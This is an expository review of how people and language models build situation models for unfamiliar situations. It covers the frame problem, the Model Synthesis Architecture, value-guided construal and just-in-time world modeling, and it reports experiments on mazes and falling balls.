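# Building situation models on the fly: how people and language models handle unfamiliar situations

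## What a situation model is and why unfamiliar situations test it

A situation model represents the people and objects in a particular situation, how they relate, what causes what, and what anyone is trying to achieve. A reasoner can update it and draw conclusions from it. Psychologists introduced the term to explain how readers understand texts, and researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence. The idea matters most for situations nobody has met before. People cope with many of these, and one explanation is that they build a small model of each situation and use it to work out the answer.

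Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, give an ordinary example. Someone joins a friend's informal summer boat race and has to pick a teammate. The friend tells them that Alice rowed in high school, that Billy and Alice beat Carmen and David earlier that day, and that Elaine and Alice beat the same pair the day before, when Elaine had one of the older oars.

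The newcomer hasn't been told that an old oar slows a boat, so they have to draw that fact from general knowledge, without bringing in everything else they know about oars, Alice or universities. Picking out the few facts that matter now from everything one knows is the relevance problem. The newcomer then has to consider the facts together. Elaine won with poor equipment, so perhaps she is strong or tried hard. But Carmen and David lost twice, so perhaps they are just weak. And Alice was in both winning boats, so the more credit she gets, the less the newcomer can infer about her partner from either win. Finally, the conclusions have to agree. A newcomer who rates Elaine far above David but expects David to win a straight race between them needs another reason. Coherence is this kind of agreement among related judgments, as if they all came from one model.

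It is hard to do all this at once. Cognitive scientists have long built probabilistic models that match human judgments well in one domain, such as tug-of-war, but Wong and colleagues point out that each model handles only the variables its designer included. A model with no variable for equipment can't take the old oar into account. No designer can list in advance everything that might matter in a race, since injuries, weather and quarrels between teammates could all matter.

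### From Craik's small-scale models to situation models

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, argued that thought predicts events by imitating them. An engineer, for example, translates a bridge into numbers, works on the numbers, and translates the result back into steel. Craik compared this with Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the water does. The machine and the tide share what Craik called a "relation-structure", which he considered enough to make one a model of the other. A creature with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head without having to carry them out. Craik also recognized that any such model is an analogy and will break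 down somewhere.

More than 25 years later, an independent theory used the idea to explain how people understand what they hear and read. According to *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024), people build models whose structure corresponds, as far as possible, to that of the situation. Someone who hears that Billy is faster than David, and David is faster than Carmen, can mentally line up the three and see that Billy is faster than Carmen without using a rule of logic.

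Some of the better evidence for this theory comes from mistakes. Suppose that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. Suppose also that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most people conclude that she is looking at the TV. That doesn't follow, because the half about Mark may be the true one, and Jane may be kneeling there with her eyes shut. The theory predicts this error because it holds that people picture what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. Johnson-Laird, who founded the theory, and Ragni acknowledge a competing account of the mistake, but the prediction still counts in the theory's favor because it was made in advance and could have failed.

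Until the early 1980s, most cognitive psychologists thought of reading as storing a representation of the text. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) credits two 1983 books with changing that view. Philip Johnson-Laird wrote of "mental models" in one, and Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch wrote of "situation models" in the other. Van Dijk and Kintsch's definition, which Gernsbacher quotes, covers "the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation, a text is about".

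Graesser and Zwaan describe three levels of understanding from Kintsch's work. The surface code holds the exact wording, which readers usually keep only for the latest clause. The textbase holds the propositions the text states, without their exact wording. The situation model represents what the text is about and draws on the reader's prior knowledge. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson illustrate the difference between a textbase and a situation model with a passage on heart valves. A reader with a correct textbase can recite the passage and say that it is about valves. To work out how the heart functions, the reader must also recall how the chambers are arranged and fit the valves between them.

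A 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks, which Zwaan and Radvansky retell, shows that the levels are distinct in memory too. Listeners heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Many later wrongly "recognised" a sentence in which the fish swam beneath it, meaning the log. Other listeners heard that the turtles rested beside the log, and the same change of pronoun rarely fooled them. If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, but if they are beside it, the new sentence puts the fish in a different place. People had apparently stored the scene. However, *Visuospatial working memory and the construction of a spatial situation model* notes that listeners may build the spatial part of a model only incompletely.

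### Schemas and world models

A situation model represents a single instance of a situation (a token), whereas a schema is stored knowledge of a stereotyped kind of situation (a type). In Zwaan and Radvansky's restaurant example, the schema contains waiters, menus, and a bill at the end, while the situation model represents lunch with K. at Chez Pierre on a particular Thursday in October.

Schemas supply parts for situation models. In a study of children's memory for a text about a soccer match, third-graders who knew the game well recalled 54% of the text's ideas, while seventh-graders who did not know the game recalled 42%. In Zwaan and Radvansky's explanation, the younger children could build a model of the match from knowledge they already had, while the older ones had to start almost from nothing.

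A world model is also general, but it represents how an environment works, such as how oars, stamina and current determine the speed of any boat, or what the rules of a game allow. A situation model represents a particular case, such as yesterday's race or the state of a game after the tenth move. A person can understand rowing very well and still misremember who shared a boat with whom. The terms are not always used this way, and Wong and colleagues call the small models that people build for an occasion "world models".

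### What language models learn, and what counts as unfamiliar to them

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers use an enormous body of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train the network on examples of requests with good answers, and often adjust the weights further to favor answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

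A model can still do new things with what a user types. If a user tells it that in this club a "glim" is a race that the slower boat wins, it may answer correctly who won yesterday's glim. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means that the text a model is given changes its behaviour without changing its weights. Written reasoning extends this ability. When a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, it uses the earlier steps to compute the later ones, so a partial result such as "Alice was in both winning boats" stays available. Reasoning models are language models trained to do this at length. The written steps may describe something like a situation model, or they may only resemble the reasoning in the training text, and a reader cannot tell which from the steps alone.

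Whether a situation is new to such a system is surprisingly hard to say. Most machine-learning theory assumes, as Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, note, that training and test examples come from the same distribution, roughly the same source with the same frequencies. An input is out of distribution when it differs in some relevant way from what the system was trained on. For a language model the training source is a blend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes it as

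P_pre = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M,

where each P is one source of text and each α is its share. The task for which someone later uses the model has its own distribution, Q. The gap between P_pre and Q can come from a new dialect, a new law or a new software tool. Sometimes the inputs look the same and the right answer has changed, as when a word of abuse becomes slang for praise, a case that the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes.

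No agreed measure of this gap exists for text. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) explain in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that nobody knows the true distribution of text, so researchers have to rely on proxies, and that most earlier tests of robustness assumed a shift without measuring it. One of their proxies, a score called MAUVE, falls towards 0 as two collections of text grow less alike. It averaged 0.54 for real user requests from different periods, but only 0.05 for requests from different places, such as California and Tokyo, even though these were all in English.

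Researchers get around this problem by creating the novelty themselves. Suresh and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on clean children's stories and then gave it text with typos, which were essentially absent from its training data. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) takes a task that a model can do and changes something around it, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about prices. These are clean tests, but "new" can mean many things. A typo makes a sentence unusual without changing the situation it describes, whereas Elaine's old oar changes the situation but is described in ordinary English. The canoe-racing stories fall somewhere in between. Wong and colleagues argue that these stories could not have appeared in any model's training data, but they gave them the same causal structure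 as the widely published tug-of-war problems.

### Reusing answers or building a model

A system can handle a new case in two broad ways. It can find stored responses to similar cases and adapt them, for example by recalling that strong rowers win and picking the person who rowed in high school. Or it can construct a model of this race and derive the answer from it. The two overlap because construction also draws on memory, as the soccer study suggests, but only construction combines the pieces into a representation of this case and uses it to answer. A single correct answer doesn't show which method the system used. "Pick Alice" may come from working out who sat in which boat or from the word "crew". Four signs would help to tell the two methods apart.

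A constructed model should respond to a new detail that matters and ignore one that doesn't. If the newcomer hears that Elaine's oar cracked halfway through the race, their estimate of Elaine should rise, but hearing that the oar was green shouldn't change it. Suresh and colleagues put typos into 5% of the words in the questions of a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model whose written steps mostly suggested that it had spotted the typos. These drops suggest that the models rely on surface form, but they don't prove it, because a typo can destroy information as well as disturb the wording.

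Coherence across several questions is harder to produce from stored answers than a single correct answer. Wong and colleagues asked eight linked questions about each of their stories: three about athletes' lasting strength, three about how those athletes performed in a particular match, and two about future matches. A lucky association might get any one of these right, but it is difficult to make all eight answers fit together unless they have a common source. However, a mistaken situation model also gives coherent answers. A language model that has access to its earlier answers, as the ones in this study did, may also just keep later answers consistent with them, so a stricter test would put each question in a fresh conversation.

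The same representation should also serve a task that nobody mentioned at the start. After picking a teammate, the newcomer should be able to propose a fair handicap for the next race, or explain to Carmen why her boat lost. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses a modest version of this test. In its passages, a character moves an object, and some questions concern another character whose belief about the object's location may be out of date. In 192 passages, the researchers changed only the name in the last sentence, so that the question concerned the character who moved the object. A language model with an accurate situation model should then favour the new location. Both versions are still about where something is, so passing them is weaker evidence of a situation model than proposing a fair handicap would be.

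A situation model also helps a reasoner revise its conclusions after a surprise. Suppose it turns out that Carmen and David's boat had a slow leak on both days. Their defeats are now weak evidence about their ability, and the victories are weaker evidence about Elaine and Billy's. The forecast for a rematch should change too, while Alice's years of rowing in high school should count exactly as before. A reasoner with a model can change one part and work out the consequences from there, whereas a system that relies on stored responses needs a suitable one for each combination of facts. Ten facts that may each be true or false already give 1,024 combinations.

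## Theories of how a mind builds a model for one occasion

If people reason inside small models, something must determine what goes into each one. An ideal reasoner would combine everything they know, including what they know about rowing, weather and friendship, with the new facts about the races to work out how probable each answer is. Statisticians call this conditioning on what one knows.

Nobody can reason with everything they know at once, because the work grows too fast as the number of facts increases. The direct method adds up the probabilities of every combination of uncertain facts, and 300 yes-or-no facts have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts exist when most of the facts are unrelated, but no known method keeps the work manageable in every case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* points out that people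 can't even check all their beliefs for contradictions. The effort would also be mostly wasted, since only a small part of what anyone knows is likely to matter on a given occasion.

So a reasoner has to ignore nearly everything, and still notice the old oar.

### The frame problem

The artificial intelligence researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a narrow version of this difficulty in 1969, when they were trying to describe actions in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simple case. A program knows that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because the program has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. A programmer can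 add that rule, but covering M actions and N properties this way takes almost M × N rules, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a property unchanged. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the narrow problem is now more or less solved.

Philosophers borrowed the name for the harder problem of deciding which facts to reconsider after an action. A robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard has to update its record of where the cup is, but it can leave the room temperature alone. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot could save effort by updating only the facts that its action directly concerns, which Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, but it would sometimes miss indirect changes like the spoon's new location. To be sure of catching them all, it would have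 to keep checking, with no obvious point at which to stop. Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't help much, because relevance depends on what the robot is doing. When it is making tea, the important thing about the cup is that it can now hold tea, but when it is cleaning the cupboard, the important thing is the patch of shelf where the cup stood. A designer could write rules about what matters in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context, which requires identifying its relevant features. Hubert Dreyfus saw this as an infinite regress. Fodor added that, as in the boat race, nothing can be excluded in advance. Fast memory isn't enough either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after somebody has thought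 to search for those two words.

One reply is that people don't solve the problem either. They often overlook things, as beginners at chess do. This reply lowers the standard that a theory has to meet, but Fodor seems right that it doesn't explain how people come to consider some things and overlook others. In discussing theories that appeal to rules of thumb, van Rooij (2018) warns that taking shortcuts doesn't automatically make a calculation feasible. Access to information may not be the main difficulty, either. Brooke-Wilson (2023), in *How Is Perception Tractable?*, argues that perception faces much deeper computational challenges than access to information. If thinking is similar, a reasoner needs both a small set of facts and a form in which those facts are easy to compute with.

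### The Model Synthesis Architecture

Tyler Brooke-Wilson proposed a way of meeting both needs in a 2023 doctoral dissertation at MIT, *Bounded Rationality as a Strategy for Cognitive Science*. The proposal is the Model Synthesis Architecture, or MSA, and Wong and colleagues, who include Brooke-Wilson, set it out in four short formulas. Let A stand for the answers, τ (the Greek letter tau) for the task, including whatever the reasoner has just heard, and K for everything the reasoner knows. The ideal reasoner would compute

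P(A | τ, K),

the probability of each answer given the task and all that knowledge. The MSA first replaces K with a small relevant part of it, K′:

P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | τ, K).

For the newcomer at the boat race, K′ might contain the facts that strong rowers are faster, that effort varies from day to day, and that old oars slow a boat. The approximation is good if adding the rest of the newcomer's knowledge would hardly change the answer.

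A list of relevant facts isn't yet something to calculate with. "Old oars slow a boat" has to become a claim about whose boat, and roughly how much. So the reasoner turns the task and K′ into a model, M, with definite variables, causes and probabilities, and answers from that:

P(A | M) ≈ P(A | τ, K′).

Many models would do, and the reasoner has to settle on one. In the MSA they come up with k candidates and keep the one with the highest score for usefulness, Φ (phi):

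M = the Mᵢ with the largest Φ(Mᵢ, τ), for i = 1, …, k.

The score might weigh the accuracy a model is likely to give against the effort of reasoning with it. The comparison is less demanding than it looks, because it covers only the candidates that came to mind. But if all of those candidates leave out something important, such as the oars, the chosen model will too.

The MSA divides thinking into building a model and reasoning inside it, and either step can go wrong without the other. A newcomer who forgets about the oars may underrate Elaine even if they do everything else perfectly, while one who remembers them may still get the arithmetic wrong. The division also explains how people could be coherent without knowing everything. The newcomer's answers about the race all come from the same M, but they may conflict with beliefs that M leaves out.

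Cognitive scientists have studied reasoning inside a given model for decades, and the MSA can use their methods. They know much less about how the model gets built. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, suggests that people recall fragments of models they built for similar problems, adapt them and join them together, with language as an index to the stored fragments. In the computer version by Wong and colleagues, a language model does the recalling and writes M as a probabilistic program, which is code that describes uncertain causes and effects and can be run to compute probabilities. This partly answers Dreyfus, because a system with learned associations can suggest sensible candidates for what matters in a canoe race without anyone having written rules for it. We understand how it does this only slightly better than how people do, and Tenenbaum considers it an open question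 whether the brain works this way at all.

### What it costs to forget the oars

A constructed example shows what is at stake in the choice of model. A rower is strong or weak with equal odds. With ordinary oars, strong rowers win 80% of their races and weak rowers win 40%. The rower wins a race, so the probability that they are strong is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60, or 67%.

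With old oars, strong rowers win 60% of the time and weak rowers only 15%. Now the same win gives

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.30 / 0.375, or 80%.

Old oars hurt weak rowers more, so a win with them is better evidence of strength. A reasoner whose model leaves out the oars will still put the probability of strength at 67% after such a win, however carefully they calculate. They will also underestimate rowers who lose with old oars, because a loss with ordinary oars lowers the probability of strength to 25%, but a loss with old ones lowers it only to 32%.

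Whether the mistake matters depends on the decision. Suppose the next race uses ordinary oars. Someone who puts the rower's strength at 80% gives the rower a 72% chance of winning, while someone who forgot the old oars gives a 67% chance. If the other candidate for the team has a 60% chance, both people pick the rower, so forgetting the oars makes no difference. If the other candidate has a 70% chance, the person who forgot picks the wrong one.

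Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, made this trade-off exact. They treated a person's knowledge as one huge network of causes and effects, and asked which smaller network would serve best for a particular question. Their answer is the one that minimises

KL(P ‖ P*) + c(P*).

Here P is the full network's probabilities for the thing in question, and P* is the smaller network's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far P* departs from P, and c is the effort of using the smaller network. In the rowing example, 67% in place of 80% loses about 0.06 bits. If keeping track of the oars adds more than that to c, the reasoner should forget them. Leaving out the colour of the oars loses nothing, so the reasoner should drop it if tracking it adds anything to c.

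A cruder model can even produce more accurate guesses. In one of Icard and Goodman's examples, Mary is wearing cycling gloves, and the reasoner must judge whether she has her bicycle with her. In one version, the full model puts the probability at 67%, because she may be wearing them only because she lost her other gloves. A model that leaves out the lost gloves gives 95.5%, a much worse estimate. But a reasoner who guesses by imagining a single possible case and going with it is right about 56% of the time with the full model and about 66% with the crude one, because its inflated estimate leads them to choose the likelier answer more often.

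### Value-guided construal

When a task requires planning and not just judgment, the value of a model depends on what its plans achieve. Theories of planning have mostly assumed that the planner represents the whole task and then limits the search. In Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's classic account, a chess player has the full board and all the rules in mind but examines only promising moves. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people also simplify their representation of the task.

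They call the simplified version a construal. It keeps some of the causes and effects in a task and leaves out others. Someone rearranging a living room may keep in mind that pulling the coffee table moves it, and leave out the couch. Their plan works perfectly in the imagined room, and in the real one they back into the couch. For this reason Ho and colleagues score a construal by how its plan turns out in the actual task:

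VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c).

VOR is the value of representation, π_c is the best plan someone can make using construal c, and U is what that plan achieves in reality. C is the effort of holding the construal in mind, assumed to be one unit for each element.

For example, a maze might have three walls, one of which blocks the direct route. A planner earns 10 points for going round that wall smoothly and 5 for walking into it and turning back.

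| Walls the planner attends to | What the plan earns | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the blocking wall | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Only one of the harmless walls | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The best policy is to attend only to the blocking wall. A planner who attends to all three walls earns as many points in the maze, but has more deducted for attending to two walls that made no difference. The result depends on the size of the deduction. If attending to each wall took away 6 units, the best policy would be to ignore all three, even though the planner would then bump into things.

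Value-guided construal predicts that people will lose track of a wall in plain view if it doesn't affect their choice of route, and will remember one that does, even when it is far from the route they finally take. Experiments by Ho and colleagues bore out both predictions. A theory in which people always hold the full maze in mind and limit only their search would not predict that they lose track of visible walls. But the formula for value-guided construal only states which construal would be best, and Ho and colleagues leave open how people find it.

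### Adding things just in time

Finding the best construal is a serious problem. To know exactly how useful a construal is, a planner has to know how the resulting plan would fare in the complete environment, and after working that out, the planner might as well have included everything. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, raise this objection to value-guided construal and to the analysis by Icard and Goodman, who concede that it takes a "god's eye" view. The MSA's usefulness score avoids this objection only if the reasoner can estimate it with little computation. People might estimate it from experience with similar tasks, but such experience helps least when the task is new.

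In Chen and colleagues' alternative, the planner builds the model one step at a time, without any scoring. They start with only the thing that moves, the goal, and any features that never change. They imagine one step, look at the part of the scene where the imagined object is heading, and add anything in the way to the model. Then they imagine the next step. Objects that haven't mattered for a while tend to drop out. In the three-wall maze, the imagined path heads straight for the goal and meets the blocking wall. The planner adds that wall, finds a way round and carries on, without ever adding the other two. This single imagined walk gives the same construal as the table. Comparing all the possible construals would have meant evaluating eight for this maze, and more than a million for a maze with 20 walls.

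The two accounts usually make the same predictions, but they differ in two situations. In one, a maze has two equally promising routes and a wall blocks one of them. An ideal construal always includes that wall, while a just-in-time planner includes it only if they try the blocked route first. In the other, a falling ball hits a peg but would have landed in the same place without it. An ideal construal omits the peg because it doesn't help predict where the ball lands, but a just-in-time reasoner notices it because the imagined ball ran into it. Chen and colleagues built scenes of falling balls for which the two theories make different predictions, and people's memories matched the just-in-time account.

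In mazes and ball drops, everything is in plain sight and only nearby things matter. In the boat race, the newcomer hears about the old oar but has to search memory, rather than a visible scene, for what old oars do. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may search memory in a similar step-by-step way, which is plausible, but they haven't tested it. Icard and Goodman cite a finding that fits this idea, that people often add a new cause when the facts seem to contradict each other. A newcomer might consider only strength at first, be surprised that Elaine won, and only then think about her equipment.

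### Explanations that need no model

People might recall similar occasions instead of building a model. If so, their judgments should get worse as a situation resembles fewer of the ones they remember, and a new detail should matter only if some remembered case contained it. Someone who had never seen a race with bad oars would treat Elaine's win like any other and keep their estimate near 67%. Someone with equally little experience of such races who built a model could reach 80% by knowing what oars are for. Tenenbaum thinks people both remember how similar actions turned out and simulate new ones.

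Analogy is a more flexible use of memory, because it carries over relationships and can ignore surface differences. A person who understands tug-of-war can match pulling to paddling and infer that the stronger pair should win. Evidence of analogy would include mistakes in which people apply the old structure where it doesn't fit. For example, two strong paddlers who paddle on the same side will turn their canoe in a circle, which a person couldn't predict from tug-of-war alone. Evidence of analogy doesn't count against the MSA, because Tenenbaum regards analogy as one way people find the parts for a new model. Evidence that people copied the old case whole and couldn't add steering to it would count against the MSA.

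A third tradition replaces models with simple rules. Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that theories of rational choice should fit the information and computing power that organisms actually have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Hertwig and Kozyreva, in *Bounded Rationality*, contrast this with the economist's ideal decision maker, who needs unlimited cognitive resources. *Models of Bounded Rationality for Inference* (1997) examines one of the simplest rules, "one-reason decision making", in which a person decides using a single cue. The newcomer might compare people only by the number of races they have won. If that cue picks out Alice, the choice should stay the same whatever the newcomer learns about the oars, and even if several weaker considerations together favor somebody else. In a model, those considerations would add up and could change the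 choice. Researchers can therefore test which account is right by changing the facts that the rule ignores and seeing whether the answer changes. Measuring accuracy won't distinguish the two, because a simple rule can do very well in environments that suit it.

Finally, a system might go straight from the description to the answer through learned associations, without representing the situation in between. *AI Mental Models* (2026) calls this "one-shot associative mapping" and contrasts it with building and revising a model. People often explain language models this way, and Wong and colleagues tested something close to it by having a language model answer the race questions directly. This theory predicts errors that depend on wording, inconsistent answers to linked questions, and trouble revising after a surprise. These predictions are not firm, because a system with enough training might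 learn associations that answer all the linked questions correctly. A network trained only to predict text might also come to build situation models because they help it predict. A system's answers alone can therefore make "pattern matching" more or less likely as an account of what happens inside it, but they can't settle the question.

### How a theory of model building could fail

A theory that lets people build any model can explain any answer. If someone says the rower is 67% likely to be strong, a researcher can suppose that they forgot the oars. If they say 80%, they remembered the oars, and if they say 50%, they think old oars make the result of a race random. When the researcher chooses the model after hearing the answer, the match between the two is not evidence for the theory.

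People who judge how likely a cause is to produce an effect tend to ignore other possible causes, while people who reason back from an effect to its cause take them into account. Icard and Goodman's measure of lost information fits this pattern well. On average, ignoring the other causes loses 0.36 bits in the forward direction and at least 0.92 in the backward one. But for a reasoner who imagines a single case, ignoring them reduces usefulness more in the forward direction (0.20) than in the backward one (0.04). Icard and Goodman conclude that if their theory is correct, people must be imagining many cases here. They also discuss experiments in which people ignored other causes even when this led to badly wrong predictions, and suggest that people may choose how much detail to use for a whole type of problem at once. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the paper gives no independent support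 for either, and a theory is hard to refute if such suggestions can always be added to it.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* that such failures can be useful, because systematic gaps between an idealised model and actual behaviour can lead researchers to unknown limits of the mind. To avoid merely patching the model, researchers should then check that a limit found in one experiment predicts the results of another. Chen and colleagues did a little of this when they estimated how fast people forget objects in one set of falling-ball scenes and used the same figure for the next set. Davis makes a different criticism in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, arguing that researchers who assume people approximate ideal statistical reasoning consider too few kinds of model to begin with.

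Another option is to search for the models that people actually used. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues did this for ARC puzzles in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026). In each puzzle, a person sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers started from a program for the correct rule and had a language model propose small edits to it. They kept an edited program only if its output exactly matched the incorrect grid that a person had drawn.

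They found such programs for 49% of the human errors they examined. On the 400 puzzles with human-written solutions, these programs were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones. The same procedure shortened programs by only 5% when applied to correct answers, so people seem to oversimplify. Reasoning models' errors showed similar signs. The method's failure on about half the errors is a strength, because if it could produce a program for any error, finding one would not be evidence of how the error arose.

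The successes are harder to interpret. The search typically found two different programs that produced the same wrong grid, so it is rarely possible to tell from one answer which rule a person used. Only about 23% of the explained errors were reproduced by programs that got even one of the puzzle's examples right, and people don't usually adopt a rule that fits none of the examples they have just seen. Although LeGris and colleagues tried to filter out slips of execution, some of the programs may describe a correct idea that someone carried out badly.

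More answers from the same person would help narrow down which model they are using. In the rowing example, the newcomer could also forecast the rower's next race with ordinary oars and another with old oars. A person whose model includes the oars should say 80% for strength, 72% for the first race and 51% for the second. A person who thinks old oars give everyone a 40% chance, regardless of strength, should say 50%, 60% and 40%. Answers of 80%, 60% and 40% would each fit one of these models, but neither model fits all three.

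## Experiments on how people simplify mazes, scenes and new games

Researchers can't observe a person's situation model directly, but they can measure what people notice, look at and remember, all of which theories of simplification predict. They have done this with mazes, balls falling through obstacles, and board games the players had never seen.

### Which obstacles people notice in a maze

Ho and colleagues showed online participants a series of mazes, each an 11-by-11 grid with a cross of black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles around it. Participants used the arrow keys to move a dot to a goal. The start, goal and obstacles changed with every maze, so people had to plan a new route each time. The whole maze was visible, so anyone who failed to notice an obstacle had still had the chance to see it.

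In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes. After each maze, they saw it again with its seven obstacles highlighted one at a time, and rated how aware they had been of each on an eight-point scale. To get predictions from the construal theory, the researchers used a computer to score each of the 128 possible sets of obstacles as a construal, then calculated from these scores how likely each obstacle was to be in a person's construal. People reported more awareness of obstacles that were more likely to be in their construal, according to the theory. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation (roughly, a typical difference from the average) in the predicted probability.

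A second version, with 162 people, tested whether people noticed some obstacles only because the dot went past them. The obstacles disappeared at the first move, and half of the trials stopped after two moves. Awareness still rose by about 0.11 per standard deviation.

A harder test used four "critical" mazes, which contained obstacles that matter for choosing a route but lie far from the best route. A wall across a tempting shortcut could be one such obstacle. After each maze, 78 people saw a green obstacle and a yellow one and had to say which had been in the maze. Each standard deviation increase in the predicted probability multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9.

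Ho and colleagues also checked whether looking or moving could produce these results without any planning. One control group looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, while waiting for a red dot to appear. Another group collected "breadcrumbs" along a route that an original participant had taken, so they made the same moves without having to plan them. After the researchers adjusted for both groups' answers, the coefficient linking the construal model to correct recall fell only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58. The coefficient for self-rated awareness fell by more than two-thirds, from 0.175 to 0.054. The recall test is the better evidence that planning shapes what people represent. Much of the awareness result probably comes from how the maze looked and the route taken through it.

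An obstacle's distance from the person's route is the most serious rival explanation. The researchers combined the construal model with ten other predictors and measured how much worse the combination fitted when they removed each one. For awareness in the first 12 mazes, removing distance worsened the fit by 1,080 points, compared with 499 for the construal model. In the critical mazes, removing the construal model worsened the fit more, by 484 points for awareness and 112 for correct recall, compared with 72 and 6 for distance. So people do seem to represent faraway obstacles that bear on their choice of route, although this evidence comes from only four mazes. In a more ordinary maze, distance predicts what a person noticed better than the construal model does.

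### Simplifying before planning or during it

Ho and colleagues took these results to show that people control how they represent a task to make planning easier. They also considered the reverse explanation, that people notice certain obstacles only because their imagined routes run into them. They tested two standard search methods that would produce this effect, and neither improved the predictions nearly as much as the construal model did.

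Chen and colleagues revived and improved the side-effect idea with their just-in-time model, in which the planner adds an obstacle to the mental model only when the imagined path meets it. They reanalysed the maze data and found that their model's predictions correlated more closely with people's responses than the construal model's did on all nine measures.

For recall in the critical mazes, the two models' predictions were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. The difference was much bigger in two experiments where the obstacles started out hidden and people uncovered them one at a time with the mouse. The first used the original mazes with 167 participants, and the second used the critical mazes with 179. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with how often people uncovered each obstacle, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the construal model. This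 comparison isn't quite fair to the construal model, because people can't pick the best set of obstacles in advance when they can't see them.

The just-in-time model was also flexible, because Chen and colleagues fitted its settings separately for each measure, as Ho's group had done with one version of their model. In six of the nine cases, the best-fitting setting made the imagined search favour squares farther from the goal. People presumably don't plan like that, so the close fit may be partly due to the search's flexibility.

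Chen and colleagues tested the more surprising claim that planners who build their model as they go can plan as well while holding fewer objects in mind. They ran both models on 40 computer-generated mazes with five to ten obstacles each. The just-in-time planner represented fewer obstacles on average because it never added the walls on routes it didn't try. In one maze, the best construal included every obstacle, since a planner who left one out might keep walking into it forever. The just-in-time planner represented only about half of them.

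This saving depends on the map staying in view. The planner can safely leave out a wall because a glance will bring it back, but someone planning from memory or from a spoken description can't look again. The saving also depends on how each model is scored. The researchers penalized each model for the length of its route, the effort of searching and the number of obstacles it represented, and the just-in-time model scored best under most combinations of penalties. When the penalty for search was high and the penalty for representation was low, it was better to include every obstacle. The construal model scored best only when search had no penalty and representation had a small one. The simulations can't show how large these penalties are for people.

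### Where a falling ball parts the two theories

In mazes, the obstacles that a planner runs into are usually the ones that matter, so Chen and colleagues turned to physical prediction. In their first such experiment, 220 people saw a ball above an array of obstacles and clicked where they thought it would land. On a third of the trials, they then saw one obstacle in two positions, the true one and one slightly to the side, and used a slider to indicate which was right and how sure they were. Recall correlated at 0.87 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at 0.82 with the construal model's, and the two sets of predictions were again mostly similar.

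So the researchers tested 50 new people on scenes for which the two models made different predictions. In some scenes, the ball was sure to hit a certain obstacle but would have landed in the same bucket, out of five, without it. In others, the ball had only about an even chance of hitting the obstacle, but a hit would change which bucket it landed in. People tended to remember the obstacle that made no difference better than the one that could change the outcome, the reverse of what the construal theory predicts. The correlation with recall was 0.84 for the just-in-time model and −0.65 for the construal model. The researchers kept the settings from the first experiment, so neither result can be due to fresh tuning.

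This is the clearest failed prediction of value-guided construal so far, but the theory has a partial defence. Ho's group proposed it for planning. Chen and colleagues adapted it to falling balls and scored each construal by how well it predicted where the ball would land. Someone who wants to picture the whole fall has a good reason to include an obstacle that the ball bounces off. The construal model might have made the right prediction if the score had included that goal.

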